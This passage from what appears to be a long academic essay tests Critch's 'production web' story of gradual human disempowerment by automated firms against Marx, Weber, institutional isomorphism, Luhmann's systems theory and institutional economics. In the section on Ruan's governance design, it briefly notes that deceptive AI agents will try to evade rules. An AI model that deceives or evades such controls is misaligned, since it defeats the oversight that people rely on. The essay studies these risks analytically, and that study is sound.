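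In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of this claim with a formal model. They found that it fails once a policy is in place, because with the right taxes and transfers almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued investment. But it can hold while people are waiting for the policy to take effect.

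A simple tax shows how this is possible. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit, which will grow to £110 in a year if he reinvests it. The government permanently takes half of whatever owners spend on themselves. He can enjoy £50 now or £55 next year, so waiting still earns him 10 per cent and he has as much reason to invest as before. Now suppose the government announces the tax today but starts collecting it next year. He can enjoy £100 now or £55 later, and he will probably spend the money at once.

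On this account, the constraint is strongest on a new government that has just announced a change of course. François Mitterrand's Socialists formed such a government in France in 1981. They nationalised banks and large companies and increased public spending. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. Block would have predicted this, but the government was also expanding the economy during an international recession while trying to hold a fixed exchange rate, which would have caused trouble for a government of any party.

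### Marx and the production web

The compulsion in Critch's production web is very close to Marx's, since a manager who would rather keep human staff is in the same position as the rival losing a shilling a day. Marx wrote that capital acquires "consciousness and a will" in the person of the capitalist. Critch takes this personification further than Marx could, because software makes the decisions in the production web and the capitalist's role no longer needs a person.

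Marx's theory of value does not extend to a fully automated economy. He held that only human labour creates new value, so such an economy would produce no surplus value, however many goods it made. His argument about costs still applies, because a company with lower costs can undersell its competitors whether or not it employs anyone.

The greatest difference between Marx's process and the production web is that Marx's process creates its own opponents. Factory owners needed workers and gathered them in one place, where they could organise. Marx observed that people who worked at home, scattered across the countryside, were less able to resist and were exploited more than factory workers. Workers nobody needs would presumably have even less power. They could vote and protest, but a strike would achieve nothing. If so, the production web would be harder to redirect than Victorian industry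 was, even if competition were equally strong.

Marxists disagree about how far capitalism sustains itself. The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel rejected the argument that workers experience their exploitation as a fair exchange, never question it, and so let capitalism reproduce itself more or less automatically. A theorist who agrees with Mandel will look for conflict where Critch describes a smooth drift. The obvious place to start is ownership, which Critch pays little attention to. The people who receive the profits as the companies automate have both a reason to resist regulation and the money to do it.

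Class interest cannot explain the end of Critch's story, though, because the owners die too. Marx's comparison with a stock swindle explains it better. Everyone in the swindle knows the crash will come, but each hopes to secure his own gains first, so that the crash hits his neighbour instead.

### Moloch or capitalism

Some sociologists find it odd that writers on AI risk describe this kind of competition without mentioning capitalism. Carrigan (2023) makes the point in a blog post about an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner on AI risk. Tegmark blamed the race to build AI on "Moloch", the demon in Scott Alexander's essay. Carrigan complains that Tegmark sometimes uses the word to mean capitalist competition and sometimes as if it named a real force that makes people act destructively.

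Carrigan's evidence is a single interview, and he asks his readers whether they have seen other examples. Critch is a poor example, because he cites Alexander's essay but explains his own stories by competitive pressure. Alexander treats capitalism as one case among several, alongside arms races. Still, because a demon has no shareholders or legal form, a writer who blames Moloch can easily overlook property and company law, which legislatures can change.

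O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that if an economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and environmental limits, AI systems developed within it are unlikely to be either. They write from the "post-growth" school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in GDP. They recommend satisficing instead, which means meeting several minimum standards at once rather than maximising any one quantity. They also propose capping the use of resources, such as the energy that data centres consume, and turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. They see a strong case for going further, by nationalising AI development or giving it to an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

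Their argument that competition for profit works against caution is essentially Marx's, and it is persuasive. They are less convincing when they suggest that building AI in a growth-oriented economy amounts to training it to pursue growth. A system's goals depend on its training, and a non-profit laboratory could also make a system with dangerous goals.

Their remedies also differ in strength. Changing the ownership of a firm does not change the prices it faces. If the rival in Marx's example were a workers' cooperative, it would have 4s. a day to share instead of 6s., and its members would have to accept less pay or adopt the new method. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm four years later because it needed far more money than donors were giving. A cap that binds every firm is more promising, for the reason the Staffordshire potters gave. Heads of AI companies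 who called for a government-backed slowdown in 2026 were asking for something similar.

The best reply to Carrigan and to O'Neill and colleagues is that this kind of rivalry does not require capitalism. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced ones and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. The Soviet Union had almost no private capitalists, but it drove its workers very hard to keep pace. A Marxist can attribute that pressure to capitalist countries, but not the rivalry between the Soviet Union and China, which were both under communist rule when they armed against each other in the 1960s and fought on their border in 1969. Nationalising AI would therefore remove the competition between firms but could leave governments racing one another, whereas a shared international institution might restrain both.

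## Weber's iron cage and why organisations grow alike

Marx asked what drives a capitalist on once capitalism is running. The German sociologist Max Weber also wanted to know how people had come to live that way. He thought religion had helped create the modern economy but was no longer needed to sustain it. In a later work he described bureaucracy, which persists for other reasons and serves whoever controls it. Readers often merge the two ideas under the phrase "iron cage". The difference matters because someone at the top of a bureaucracy can redirect it, while no one holds that position in a competitive economy.

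### From calling to compulsion

Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save. According to Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, believers looked for signs of their own salvation in steady work at a "calling", the occupation God had given them. They also disapproved of luxury, so they spent little of what they earned and accumulated capital. The Puritans' dislike of aristocratic life kept them from investing this capital in country estates.

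At first this way of life tended to undermine itself, because it made people rich. Weber compares it with medieval monasteries, where hard work and plain living produced wealth, which weakened discipline until a reformer restored it. He quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion would always make people industrious and frugal, and therefore rich, and that riches would destroy their religion. At that stage the process depended on conviction, which had to be renewed regularly.

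By Weber's own time, capitalism no longer needed religious motives. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," he wrote. Machine production now determined how everyone lived, whatever they believed, and competition kept people working this way, much as in Marx's account. Weber adds that the motives that start a process can differ from the pressures that maintain it. Benjamin Franklin had the Puritans' attitude to work without the religion behind it, and Weber thought that in the United States the pursuit of wealth was turning into a kind of sport.

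A process can therefore become agent-agnostic over time. The early Methodists' industriousness depended on their faith at first but continued after the faith ended, so studying only the early period could have led someone to predict wrongly that the two would end together.

Scholars still dispute the religious origin. The economist Davide Cantoni compared 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. This counts against Weber's account of how the order began, but not against his account of the later compulsion. Weber warned against replacing a one-sided materialist explanation of history with an equally one-sided spiritual one.

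### Cage or shell

The phrase "iron cage" comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who translated Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* in 1930. Weber wrote *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, translates as "shell as hard as steel". In 1975 Parsons could not remember having had John Bunyan in mind, but in 1979 he was fairly sure that he had taken the phrase from Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which a man in despair sits in an iron cage.

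Calling the order a shell rather than a cage affects the theory. A cage can hold anyone, and a prisoner in it keeps his abilities and wishes and will leave if someone opens the door. A shell is part of the animal that lives in it. Baehr argues that Weber feared capitalism was producing a new kind of person, comfortable and pleased with himself, who would not want to leave. An order that works like a shell lasts partly because it forms people to fit it, as Bourdieu thought French schools did, so it may be less agent-agnostic than one that works like a cage.

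Baehr also thinks it is a mistake to write of Weber's "iron cage of bureaucracy", since the famous passage is about capitalism. The mistake is understandable, because in 1917 Weber used the word *Gehäuse* again and called bureaucratic organisation a "living machine". He wrote that it was building the shell of a future serfdom, together with the lifeless machines of the factory. He did not think that abolishing private capitalism would break this shell, because state officials would then rule alone. He already considered workers and clerks in Prussia's state mines and railways less free than those in private companies, since they had no rival power to turn to. The same objection applies to proposals to nationalise AI companies.

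### An apparatus for any master

Weber set out the features of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, which was unfinished when he died in 1920. In a bureaucracy, rules give each official fixed duties and limited powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones but do not simply take over their work, and vacant posts go to new appointees. Officials have specialised training, keep written files, and separate public money from their own. They don't own their posts, although office-holders in much of Europe once did. Weber found the same arrangement in large companies, the Catholic Church and mass political parties.

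A modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office, rather than to a particular lord as a feudal vassal did, so the loyalty can outlast both the official and the ruler.

Several feedbacks keep such an apparatus running. Officials depend on it for their salaries and careers, so they share an interest in its survival. The public depends on services that nobody else has the training to provide. Weber thought habit mattered even more than written records. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to abolish property rights by destroying the documents that recorded them, which Weber considered naive because people would go on observing the rules they were used to. Anyone who restores order after a revolt or a military defeat appeals to the same habit, and if the appeal succeeds, the apparatus will "snap into gear" again.

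A bureaucracy is vulnerable to a loss of revenue. A ruler without steady tax income may have to let officials collect taxes for themselves, and they then start to treat their districts as private property. A bureaucracy can therefore survive losing its staff one by one but still disintegrate when the ruler runs out of money.

Weber claims that trained officials will work for an enemy who has occupied their country, provided the enemy replaces the people at the top. He also describes how Otto von Bismarck spent years turning his fellow ministers into dependent subordinates. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see them carry on as if some minor figure had left.

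Later events partly support Weber. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, the Dutch government fled to London and the senior civil servants stayed. That autumn almost all Dutch officials signed forms stating whether they were Jewish, and the occupiers used the forms to dismiss the Jewish officials. But in Norway in 1942, most teachers refused to join a compulsory Nazi-led union. The government arrested about a thousand of them and still had to give up its plans for the union. Refusing together helped the teachers, as it had helped the English teachers who stopped supervising lunch breaks.

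### Who sets the goals

A bureaucracy works in much the same way whoever staffs or controls it, but its results depend heavily on what the person in control wants. The same tax office can fund hospitals or a war. In Critch's production web, by contrast, no chief executive or minister is in a position to change the result. A bureaucracy fits his definition of a robust agent-agnostic process only if the outcome in question is that the bureaucracy survives and keeps working in the same way.

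A dictator who captures a ministry gets an instrument that already works, so it is vital to control who can reach the top.

Weber thought that orders from above do not always prevail. He compared the political master, whether king, parliament or people, to a "dilettante" facing an expert. Officials also strengthen their position by keeping secrets, including many that their work does not require. He wrote that their own interest in power usually determines what a vague goal, such as the national interest, means in practice. But he declined to conclude that bureaucrats were becoming the real rulers. A society can depend on its officials without obeying them, just as ancient economies depended on slaves who did not rule.

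### Why organisations grow alike

Weber attributed the spread of bureaucracy mainly to its technical superiority. He thought it was faster, more precise and more predictable than the alternatives, much as a machine outperforms handwork. It advanced most slowly where an older arrangement worked well, as in England, where local notables ran much of the administration. On this account, organisations grow alike because bureaucracy is the most effective way to organise their work.

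In 1983 the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that this was no longer the main reason. The engine of bureaucratisation, according to DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, had moved from the competitive market to the state and the professions. They described three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field more similar:

- Coercive pressure comes from law and from organisations that others depend on. A charity that wants a government grant must keep its accounts in the form the ministry demands.
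- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not know what will work copy an organisation that seems to be succeeding.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training bring the same ideas to whichever organisation hires them.

DiMaggio and Powell expected more convergence where organisations depend on a central source of funds, have ambiguous goals or recruit from the same professional schools. The people may all be trying to improve their own organisation, yet together they make the field more uniform.

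The practice they adopt need not be more efficient. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), had already argued that much formal structure is a "myth" that brings an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps with the work. Managers often keep such structures apart from their staff's daily work. A company might open an ethics office because respectable companies have one, while its other departments carry on as before. Increasingly similar organisation charts are therefore weak evidence that organisations are behaving more alike.

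This kind of convergence also lacks the fixed direction of the production web. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that hospitals or universities will come to resemble one another, but not what they will look like, because that can depend on which of them happened to seem successful when the others were looking for a model. Normative pressure also works only as long as newcomers have had the usual training.

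Beckert (2010) argues that the same pressures can also drive organisations apart. For example, coercive pressure split one kind of bank into two in 1933, when the US Congress made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities.

### Civil service reform in American cities

The best-known test of these ideas concerns municipal jobs. In most American cities in the late nineteenth century, politicians who won an election rewarded their supporters with jobs. Civil service reform introduced hiring by examination instead and protected employees from being fired for political reasons.

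Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied when 167 cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The states of New York, Massachusetts and Ohio required it, and their cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually. Before about 1915, larger cities and those with a larger middle class tended to adopt it sooner, but later such characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were dealing with problems of their own, while later ones were conforming to what people had come to expect of a proper city government.

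The claim about expectations is an inference, because Tolbert and Zucker did not measure legitimacy directly. If the characteristics they measured stop predicting adoption, cities may be conforming, but their decisions may also depend on something else they did not measure.

Later research attributes more of the reform's adoption to ordinary politics. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analysed how long 252 cities took to adopt the reform between 1900 and 1940. When and where cities adopted it depended largely on state rules, the electoral system, the length of politicians' terms, city size, region and the share of foreign-born residents.

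City employees had their own reasons to want secure jobs, and in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, Anzia and Trounstine examined whether they helped bring about civil service reform. They collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and used early firefighters' organisations as a sign that employees could act together. Cities with such organisations were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the early twentieth century. In Salem, Oregon, firefighters dropped leaflets across the whole city in 1932 to promote it. Well-organised cities may have differed from others in ways that also favoured reform, so Anzia and Trounstine controlled for demographics and the efforts of reform groups, and compared the same cities over time. Their results suggest that the reform spread partly because people campaigned for it, and not simply by diffusion from city to city.

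Coercive pressure increased in 1939, when Congress required state and local governments to hire on merit for jobs administering certain federal funds. Cities seldom abolished civil service once they had it. One explanation, from Weber's theory, is that the reform created secure employees with a strong interest in keeping it.

The reform also had practical effects. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied post offices in over 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905, as a federal law of 1883 gradually extended civil service protection to them. Delivery errors fell and productivity rose, most of all in election years, when politicians would otherwise have replaced many of the staff. Rauch (1995), in *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, found that cities with civil service later spent a larger share of their budgets on long-term projects such as roads and sewers.

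These findings do not refute DiMaggio and Powell, who needed to show only that organisations can converge without becoming more efficient. The post offices had no choice about the reform and still improved, so knowing why an organisation adopted a practice does not settle whether the practice works, or vice versa.

### Institutional logics and AI alignment

Organisations often face several models at once. A hospital's doctors may judge a treatment by professional standards while its managers judge it by cost. Sociologists call the sets of beliefs and practices behind such judgements "institutional logics". Each logic shapes what people consider a reasonable decision and who they think has the right to make it. Sociologists usually list the sources of these logics as the family, the community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation.

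Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio used the idea to study American college textbook publishers between 1958 and 1990. In the earlier years, executives saw publishing as a profession and built their lists through relationships with authors. Later they saw it as a business and paid more attention to acquisitions and market position. The job of running a publishing house still existed, but the standard for doing it well had changed.

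In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) propose applying this approach to AI developers. Developers commonly align a model by having people or other AI systems compare its answers, and by giving it written principles. Someone must decide whom to hire as raters, what instructions to give them and how to settle disagreements. Existing disclosure rules mostly concern models, data and procedures. Sarkar and Faik propose adding "structural transparency", in which analysts disclose the institutional pressures behind such decisions.

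Their method has five parts. The analyst first identifies the logics behind a developer's choices by comparing its practices with standard types, counting telling phrases in its documents or interviewing staff. The analyst then asks whether a second logic, such as concern for affected communities, guides decisions alongside the main one (a "hybrid") or only supplies attractive language (a "hijacked" logic). A real hybrid should last, shape how the organisation evaluates its work, and come with a credible way to resolve conflicts. The last three parts examine how the system may disrupt the fields that adopt it, how the organisation responds to outside pressure, and which harms are likely to follow.

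The distinction between hybrid and hijacked logics is the most useful part because it guards against the kind of ceremonial structure that Meyer and Rowan described, but it is hard to apply. Sarkar and Faik's only worked example is an imaginary university that buys an AI tutoring system. They classify its mixture of professional and market logics as a hybrid, partly because the university has a long-term contract with the vendor. But a long contract shows only that the commercial arrangement will last, and teaching standards could decline while it runs.

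The method also cannot show that the pressures determined the choices. An analyst could learn more by comparing several developers under similar commercial pressure. If they made similar choices under very different leaders, that would support the structural explanation.

### Discretion and charisma

Weber's critics object that officials are not cogs. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that teachers, police officers and social workers have so much discretion that their decisions in effect become the policy. Officials in the same job can decide very differently. A 2007 study of US asylum cases found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, and another in the same court to 88 per cent.

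Weber had considered a version of this objection. In his chapter on bureaucracy, he described the idea of a judge as a vending machine that takes in documents and fees and dispenses a verdict, and noted how angrily his contemporaries rejected it. He accepted that officials have latitude, but denied that it was like a feudal lord's freedom to grant favours, because an official must have reasons that others can debate, based either on a rule or on a weighing of ends and means.

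His reply shows that discretion has limits, but those limits may be wide. Both judges in Miami could presumably give reasons for their decisions, yet the outcome of an applicant's case depended heavily on which of them heard it.

Another objection is that exceptional leaders break routines. Weber took this seriously. He used "charisma" to mean authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts, and at the end of *The Protestant Ethic* he allowed that "entirely new prophets" might yet arise. But charismatic rule is hard to sustain. The followers want a secure living and the leader eventually dies, so the movement acquires salaries, offices and rules of succession, a process Weber called routinisation.

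A modern leader also needs a bureaucracy to get anything done. Weber observed that elected mayors, working through officials they had appointed themselves, were largely responsible for the great reforms of American city government. He thought bureaucracy was making revolutions less and less possible, and that coups were replacing them, as in France. A leader who comes to power in a coup can keep almost every clerk in the same post and still give them very different work.

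## Luhmann: society as communication that reproduces itself

Marx's capitalists and Weber's clerks are replaceable, but they are still members of society. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead held that society consists only of communication and that human beings belong to its environment. He developed this view partly in response to Talcott Parsons, Weber's translator, with whom he studied briefly in the early 1960s.

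### Parsons's four functions

Parsons argued that a society must fulfil four functions to last. Adaptation means obtaining resources and making them usable, which is mainly the work of the economy. Goal attainment means choosing collective aims and mobilising people to pursue them, as governments do. Integration means coordinating members and settling their conflicts. Latency, or pattern maintenance, means passing on values and a sense of identity, for example in families and schools. The scheme is usually called AGIL, after the functions' initials.

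The scheme is largely agent-agnostic, since village elders and professional judges can both settle disputes. It also includes a kind of control, in which shared values shape a society's norms, norms limit what its government can do, and the government disciplines the economy. *Governance by Design* (Ruan 2026), a plan for governing societies of AI agents, compares this with central heating, in which a thermostat directs a furnace that has far more energy. But a society's need to settle disputes does not guarantee that anyone will settle them.

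Luhmann kept the idea that modern society has specialised systems but dropped the expectation that shared values would hold them together. He also changed what the systems consist of. Parsons's systems consisted of actions, which need someone to perform them.

### Communication without people

Luhmann analyses each communication as three selections. Suppose a woman who lives by a river tells her neighbour that the water smells of solvent. She has selected this information from everything she could have mentioned, and she has chosen to express it as a casual remark rather than a formal complaint. Her neighbour then selects an understanding of it, perhaps that she blames the factory upstream. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, explains that the communication is complete only with this third selection. Even if the neighbour has misunderstood her, his reply will build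 on what he understood.

Arsenic in someone's blood or fury in someone's head becomes a social event only when somebody communicates about it. Until then, the arsenic is a biochemical fact and the fury a psychological one. Luhmann used these examples in a 1985 lecture, published in Spanish as Luhmann (1996), *¿Puede la sociedad moderna evitar los peligros ecológicos?* ("Can modern society avoid ecological dangers?").

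People are therefore part of society's environment, though communication would be impossible without their minds. Bodies, minds and communication are three separate kinds of process that constantly affect one another, but none can control the others.

### Self-reproduction and closure

Luhmann borrowed the word autopoiesis, or self-production, from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell uses its genome to make proteins, which maintain the cell and help copy the genome, so the cell can make more proteins. Communication similarly produces more communication. A question leads to an answer, and a verdict leads to an appeal. A payment gives the recipient money to pay someone else.

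Such a system is operationally closed, meaning that it produces its parts only through its own operations, but it can still depend heavily on its environment. A cell takes in food and energy but builds its own structure. Likewise, a thought can prompt a remark without becoming part of the conversation.

Structural coupling is Luhmann's term for the lasting links through which closed systems disturb one another. Language couples minds with communication, and taxes couple politics with the economy. Luhmann compared the effect to resonance. *Beyond Ecological Crisis* (Bergthaller 2018) illustrates this with a singer who can shatter a wine glass by singing at its natural frequency, though the same note would not affect a brick.

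Older European societies were divided mainly by family and rank. Luhmann argued that modern society is divided by function instead, into systems such as the economy, law, science and politics. He called this functional differentiation. Each system has a binary code, a pair of values that it applies to everything it deals with. It also has what Luhmann called programmes, which determine which value applies. Programmes can change while the code stays the same. For example, a parliament can make a legal practice illegal without altering the distinction between legal and illegal.

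### A factory pollutes a river

Suppose the factory upstream really is releasing solvent. The pollution can become a topic in each system, but only under certain conditions.

| System | Code | Programmes | What the solvent can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Payment or non-payment | Prices and budgets | A cost, if someone has to pay for it |
| Law | Legal or illegal | Statutes and contracts | An offence, if a rule covers it |
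| Science | True or false | Theories and methods | A finding, if the measurements hold up |
| Politics | Government or opposition | Party programmes | An issue, if it can win or lose votes |

Solvent in a river can go on killing fish for years if it costs nobody money, breaks no rule, interests no researcher and doesn't sway voters. Even if all four systems register it, their responses don't combine into a full account of the river. A toxicologist can show that the solvent is harmful, but this does not make it illegal. A court can fine the company, but the company may find it cheaper to pay the fine than to fit a filter.

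A response in one system also changes the conditions in the others. Suppose the government wins an election by promising a strict limit on the solvent. Officials need a number, but toxicologists can give them only a range, so the officials choose the number themselves. The company then switches to a chemical that nobody has tested, or moves its factory abroad. The river may be no cleaner, even though the politicians kept their promise and the company obeyed the law.

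Luhmann thought environmental problems made the law more arbitrary. His example was children's pyjamas that resisted fire but might cause cancer. They had a clear benefit and an extremely small chance of disaster, and he could find no legal principle for weighing one against the other. Lawyers then have to ask politicians to decide each small case, although the legal system used to relieve politicians of such work.

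An environment ministry does not solve the problem, because it is another organisation with a budget, a legal mandate and a minister who wants to stay in office. Luhmann concluded that modern society has no top or centre from which anyone could represent the whole. Individuals can understand all sides of the river's pollution, and a good company director may try to. But to have much effect they must pay, sue, publish or campaign, and each of these actions is subject to the conditions of one system.

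### Ecological Communication

Luhmann expanded the lecture into a book, *Ecological Communication*, published in 1986. He asked whether modern society could adjust to dangers it had created, and his answer was largely no. This makes the book the closest precedent in sociology for Critch's stories. Luhmann remarked that people don't have to be antisocial to ruin society, and that they might bring about a catastrophe by being too social.

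Luhmann expected two kinds of failure. Sometimes a system would hardly react to an ecological danger, and sometimes a small change in one system would cause a disproportionate upheaval in another. He was also sceptical of the environmental movement's appeals to fear and morality. Fear is a powerful topic for protest because nobody can refute a person who says they are afraid, but it is also something that courts cannot regulate and scientists cannot disprove.

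Luhmann later distinguished risk from danger. In *Risk*, he calls a possible loss a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to something outside their control. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses this distinction to analyse the dispute over who was responsible for the 2011 accident. Those who decide to run a reactor see a possible meltdown as a risk they are taking, whereas residents with no say in the decision see a danger that others have imposed on them. Luhmann had noticed that people speed, smoke and gamble, yet protest against a factory planned near their homes. If he was right, better estimates of the probability won't end such disputes, because the two sides also disagree about who was entitled to decide. The same applies to a dispute between an AI company that considers a release an acceptable risk and a public that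 had no part in the decision.

Bergthaller thinks the predictions look remarkably good after thirty years. Legislators passed environmental laws, green parties entered parliaments and companies charged more for "green" products, all without the transformation that environmentalists had wanted. But the ozone layer fits the predictions less well. British scientists reported the ozone hole the day after Luhmann's lecture. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and countries have since phased out almost all production of the chemicals responsible. A Luhmannian could reply that this response also depended on separate systems, since scientists confirmed the damage, manufacturers found substitutes they could sell and diplomats wrote a treaty. That is true, but it means that systems with separate codes can still produce an adequate response, so the theory explains why coordination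 is difficult but does not predict when it will fail.

### No destination and no outside

Critch and Luhmann both explain large-scale danger without relying on particular actors, but Critch's process keeps heading for the same outcome, whereas Luhmann's theory describes a way of operating that persists. Payments lead to further payments whether the buyers are households or robotic factories, and this feedback does not determine what anyone buys. Luhmann said in 1985 that a catastrophic development was probable in the long run, because nobody centrally controls how the systems affect one another. This is a reason to expect some disaster, but not human extinction through automation in particular. To predict that, a theorist has to add a pressure in one direction, as Critch does with competition. Jan Kulveit and colleagues also treat the economy, culture and the state as interacting systems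 in their account of gradual disempowerment.

Luhmann also denied that anyone could steer society from outside. Critch's proposal to reduce competitive pressure would have to become a law, and companies would respond by recalculating their costs, as Victorian mill owners did when they bought machinery after Parliament limited working hours. Regulation can still be useful, but its results are hard to predict. *Forms of Societal Self-Steering* proposes "contextual intervention", in which a government changes the conditions to which a system responds, as an alternative to both hierarchical control and muddling through. For example, a charge on every litre of solvent would turn the pollution into a cost that the factory's accountants cannot ignore.

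### Machines in communication

If people are not part of society, replacing them with machines need not change what society consists of. For example, a payment by a trading program is still a payment. It is harder to say whether understanding, the third selection in any communication, requires a mind.

Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, compare language models with conventional software. Programmers specify what conventional software does in a formal language, so they treat a surprising result as a malfunction. A language model draws its patterns from a vast record of human communication, and even its developers cannot fully make sense of them. Zönnchen and colleagues call this a looser coupling between computers and society. They still deny that current models produce meaning as minds do, because that would require a model to distinguish between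 itself and its environment within its own operations. They offer the immune system as a comparison, since it distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so.

De Stefano (2025), in *Autopoiesis Without Life?*, adds that machine-learning systems do not produce their own components and depend on human goals, data and infrastructure. Both points describe how people currently build and run these systems, and both could change. Zönnchen and colleagues note that language models already write some of the code that programmers used to write.

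The sociologist Elena Esposito (2025) argues that generative AI is better understood as artificial communication than as artificial intelligence. A chatbot's answer can inform a reader whether or not the chatbot understands it. This is a helpful correction for risk analysis, because a machine can take over a role without having a mind. But the argument is clearest when a person reads the answer. If two programs agree on a contract that no human reads, Luhmann's followers will have to decide whether any communication took place, but the companies may owe each other money either way.

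Most of this work classifies AI systems and does not predict what they will do. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), a paper on making automated decisions explainable, is more practical. It argues that a theory which leaves people out of society might help people defend themselves by showing which decisions they should reserve for humans.

### Parsons as a blueprint

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan chose Parsons over Luhmann because Luhmann's theory has no structure for holding agents accountable to those they act for. The paper concerns OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on the open internet, and Moltbook, a social network on which more than 770,000 such agents had registered. Ruan divided each of Parsons's four functions into four, giving sixteen institutions, and divided those into 64 items to mark as present or absent. At most 19 per cent of these items were present, and Ruan found no working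 coordination between the institutions.

The score measures how closely the agents' world matches Parsons's list. It is only weak evidence that this world is about to break down, because the agents also operate within human society, where courts, companies and police perform some of the missing functions.

A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes that different agents should set the rules for a task, carry it out and check the result. A blockchain would enforce the separation, and agents that broke the rules would lose money they had deposited. The design runs on a NetX blockchain, so Ruan's organisation, the NetX Foundation, has an interest in it. Ruan concedes that a theory describing how societies work does not show why anyone should accept the authority of these institutions.

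Ruan also accepts that deceptive agents will try to evade the rules, so it relies on penalties and cryptography to enforce them. This departs sharply from Parsons, who thought social order depended on people absorbing shared values.

### Responsibility, testing and power

Luhmann's best-known critic was the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with whom he published a book-length debate in 1971. Habermas thought Luhmann had turned political questions into technical ones about keeping systems stable, which left little room for citizens to reason together about how they should live, or to hold anyone responsible. *Communicative Competencies and the Structuration of Expectations* (2010) treats the disagreement as a "creative tension" between the two theories.

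A Luhmannian can reply that holding someone responsible is itself communication. When a court makes the factory pay, it attributes the damage to a decision, and the theory can describe how it does so. But that description does not help anyone judge whether the court blamed the right party. Luhmann did not claim to offer such guidance. The German title of his interview with Treml and Heydenreich (1990) translates as "To begin with, I propose nothing at all."

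The theory is also hard to test. Luhmann held that nobody can observe communication directly, and almost any event can be interpreted as a system responding according to its own code. *Luhmann Reconsidered* (2009) asks whether the theory can support an empirical research programme. Researchers could try treating closure as a matter of degree and measuring it, for example by comparing how often judges cite scientific evidence in pollution cases and whether it changes their rulings. This would open Luhmann's claim to refutation, though he would probably have objected, since he held that a system is either closed or not a system.

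Critics of systems thinking often complain that it leaves out conflict, and Luhmann's account of the economy shows why. Governments had less control over their national economies in the 1980s than in the 1960s. Closure cannot explain the difference, because Luhmann considers the economy closed in both decades. A better explanation is that governments had chosen to let capital move freely across borders, as Britain did in 1979, and that some groups gained much more from this than others.

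Luhmann did write about power, which he regarded as the medium of politics, as money is of the economy. Late in life he also paid more attention to people the function systems exclude. Someone without an address may be unable to open a bank account, and without an account may struggle to find work. In *Globalization or World Society?*, Luhmann (1997) feared that the next century might divide people into those the systems include and those who are merely bodies trying to survive until the next day. The people in Critch's production web end up in much the same position, though Luhmann's theory is little help in working out who gains from excluding them.

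## Institutional economics: rules, path dependence and lock-in

People sometimes keep an arrangement that none of them would choose if they were starting again. Luhmann's theory doesn't explain why, but economists who study institutions look for the answer in the difficulty and expense of changing. Swedes, for example, drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. No driver could improve matters by moving to the right alone. Changing together was possible but expensive, and 83 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1955 referendum. Parliament ordered the change anyway eight years later.

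### Rules and players

The economist Douglass North defined institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. They include formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as customs and codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce both. In *Economic Performance Through Time*, North (1994) describes institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. North therefore counts a company or trade union as an organisation, although many philosophers would call it an institution.

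Organisations form to exploit the opportunities the rules create. In North's example, if a society's rules reward piracy, pirate organisations will form. Once the pirates have bought ships and learned to board other ships, they have a stake in keeping the rules that make these investments pay. A new captain inherits that stake with the ship. North adds that people with bargaining power usually make the formal rules to serve themselves, so there is no reason to expect them to benefit society as a whole.

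Informal rules can survive even a complete change of the formal ones. In his 1990 book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, North points out that Japanese culture survived the American occupation after the Second World War. He also cites Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County in rural California, where neighbours settled disputes over stray cattle by custom and almost never took legal action. A reformer who replaces the formal laws may therefore change less than expected. But people can also rewrite the rules they live under, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found among some groups that share fisheries and pastures.

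### Saving on the cost of dealing

John Wallis and North estimated that transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing agreements, took up 45 per cent of US national product in 1970. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that people choose between markets, long-term contracts and firms largely to keep these costs down.

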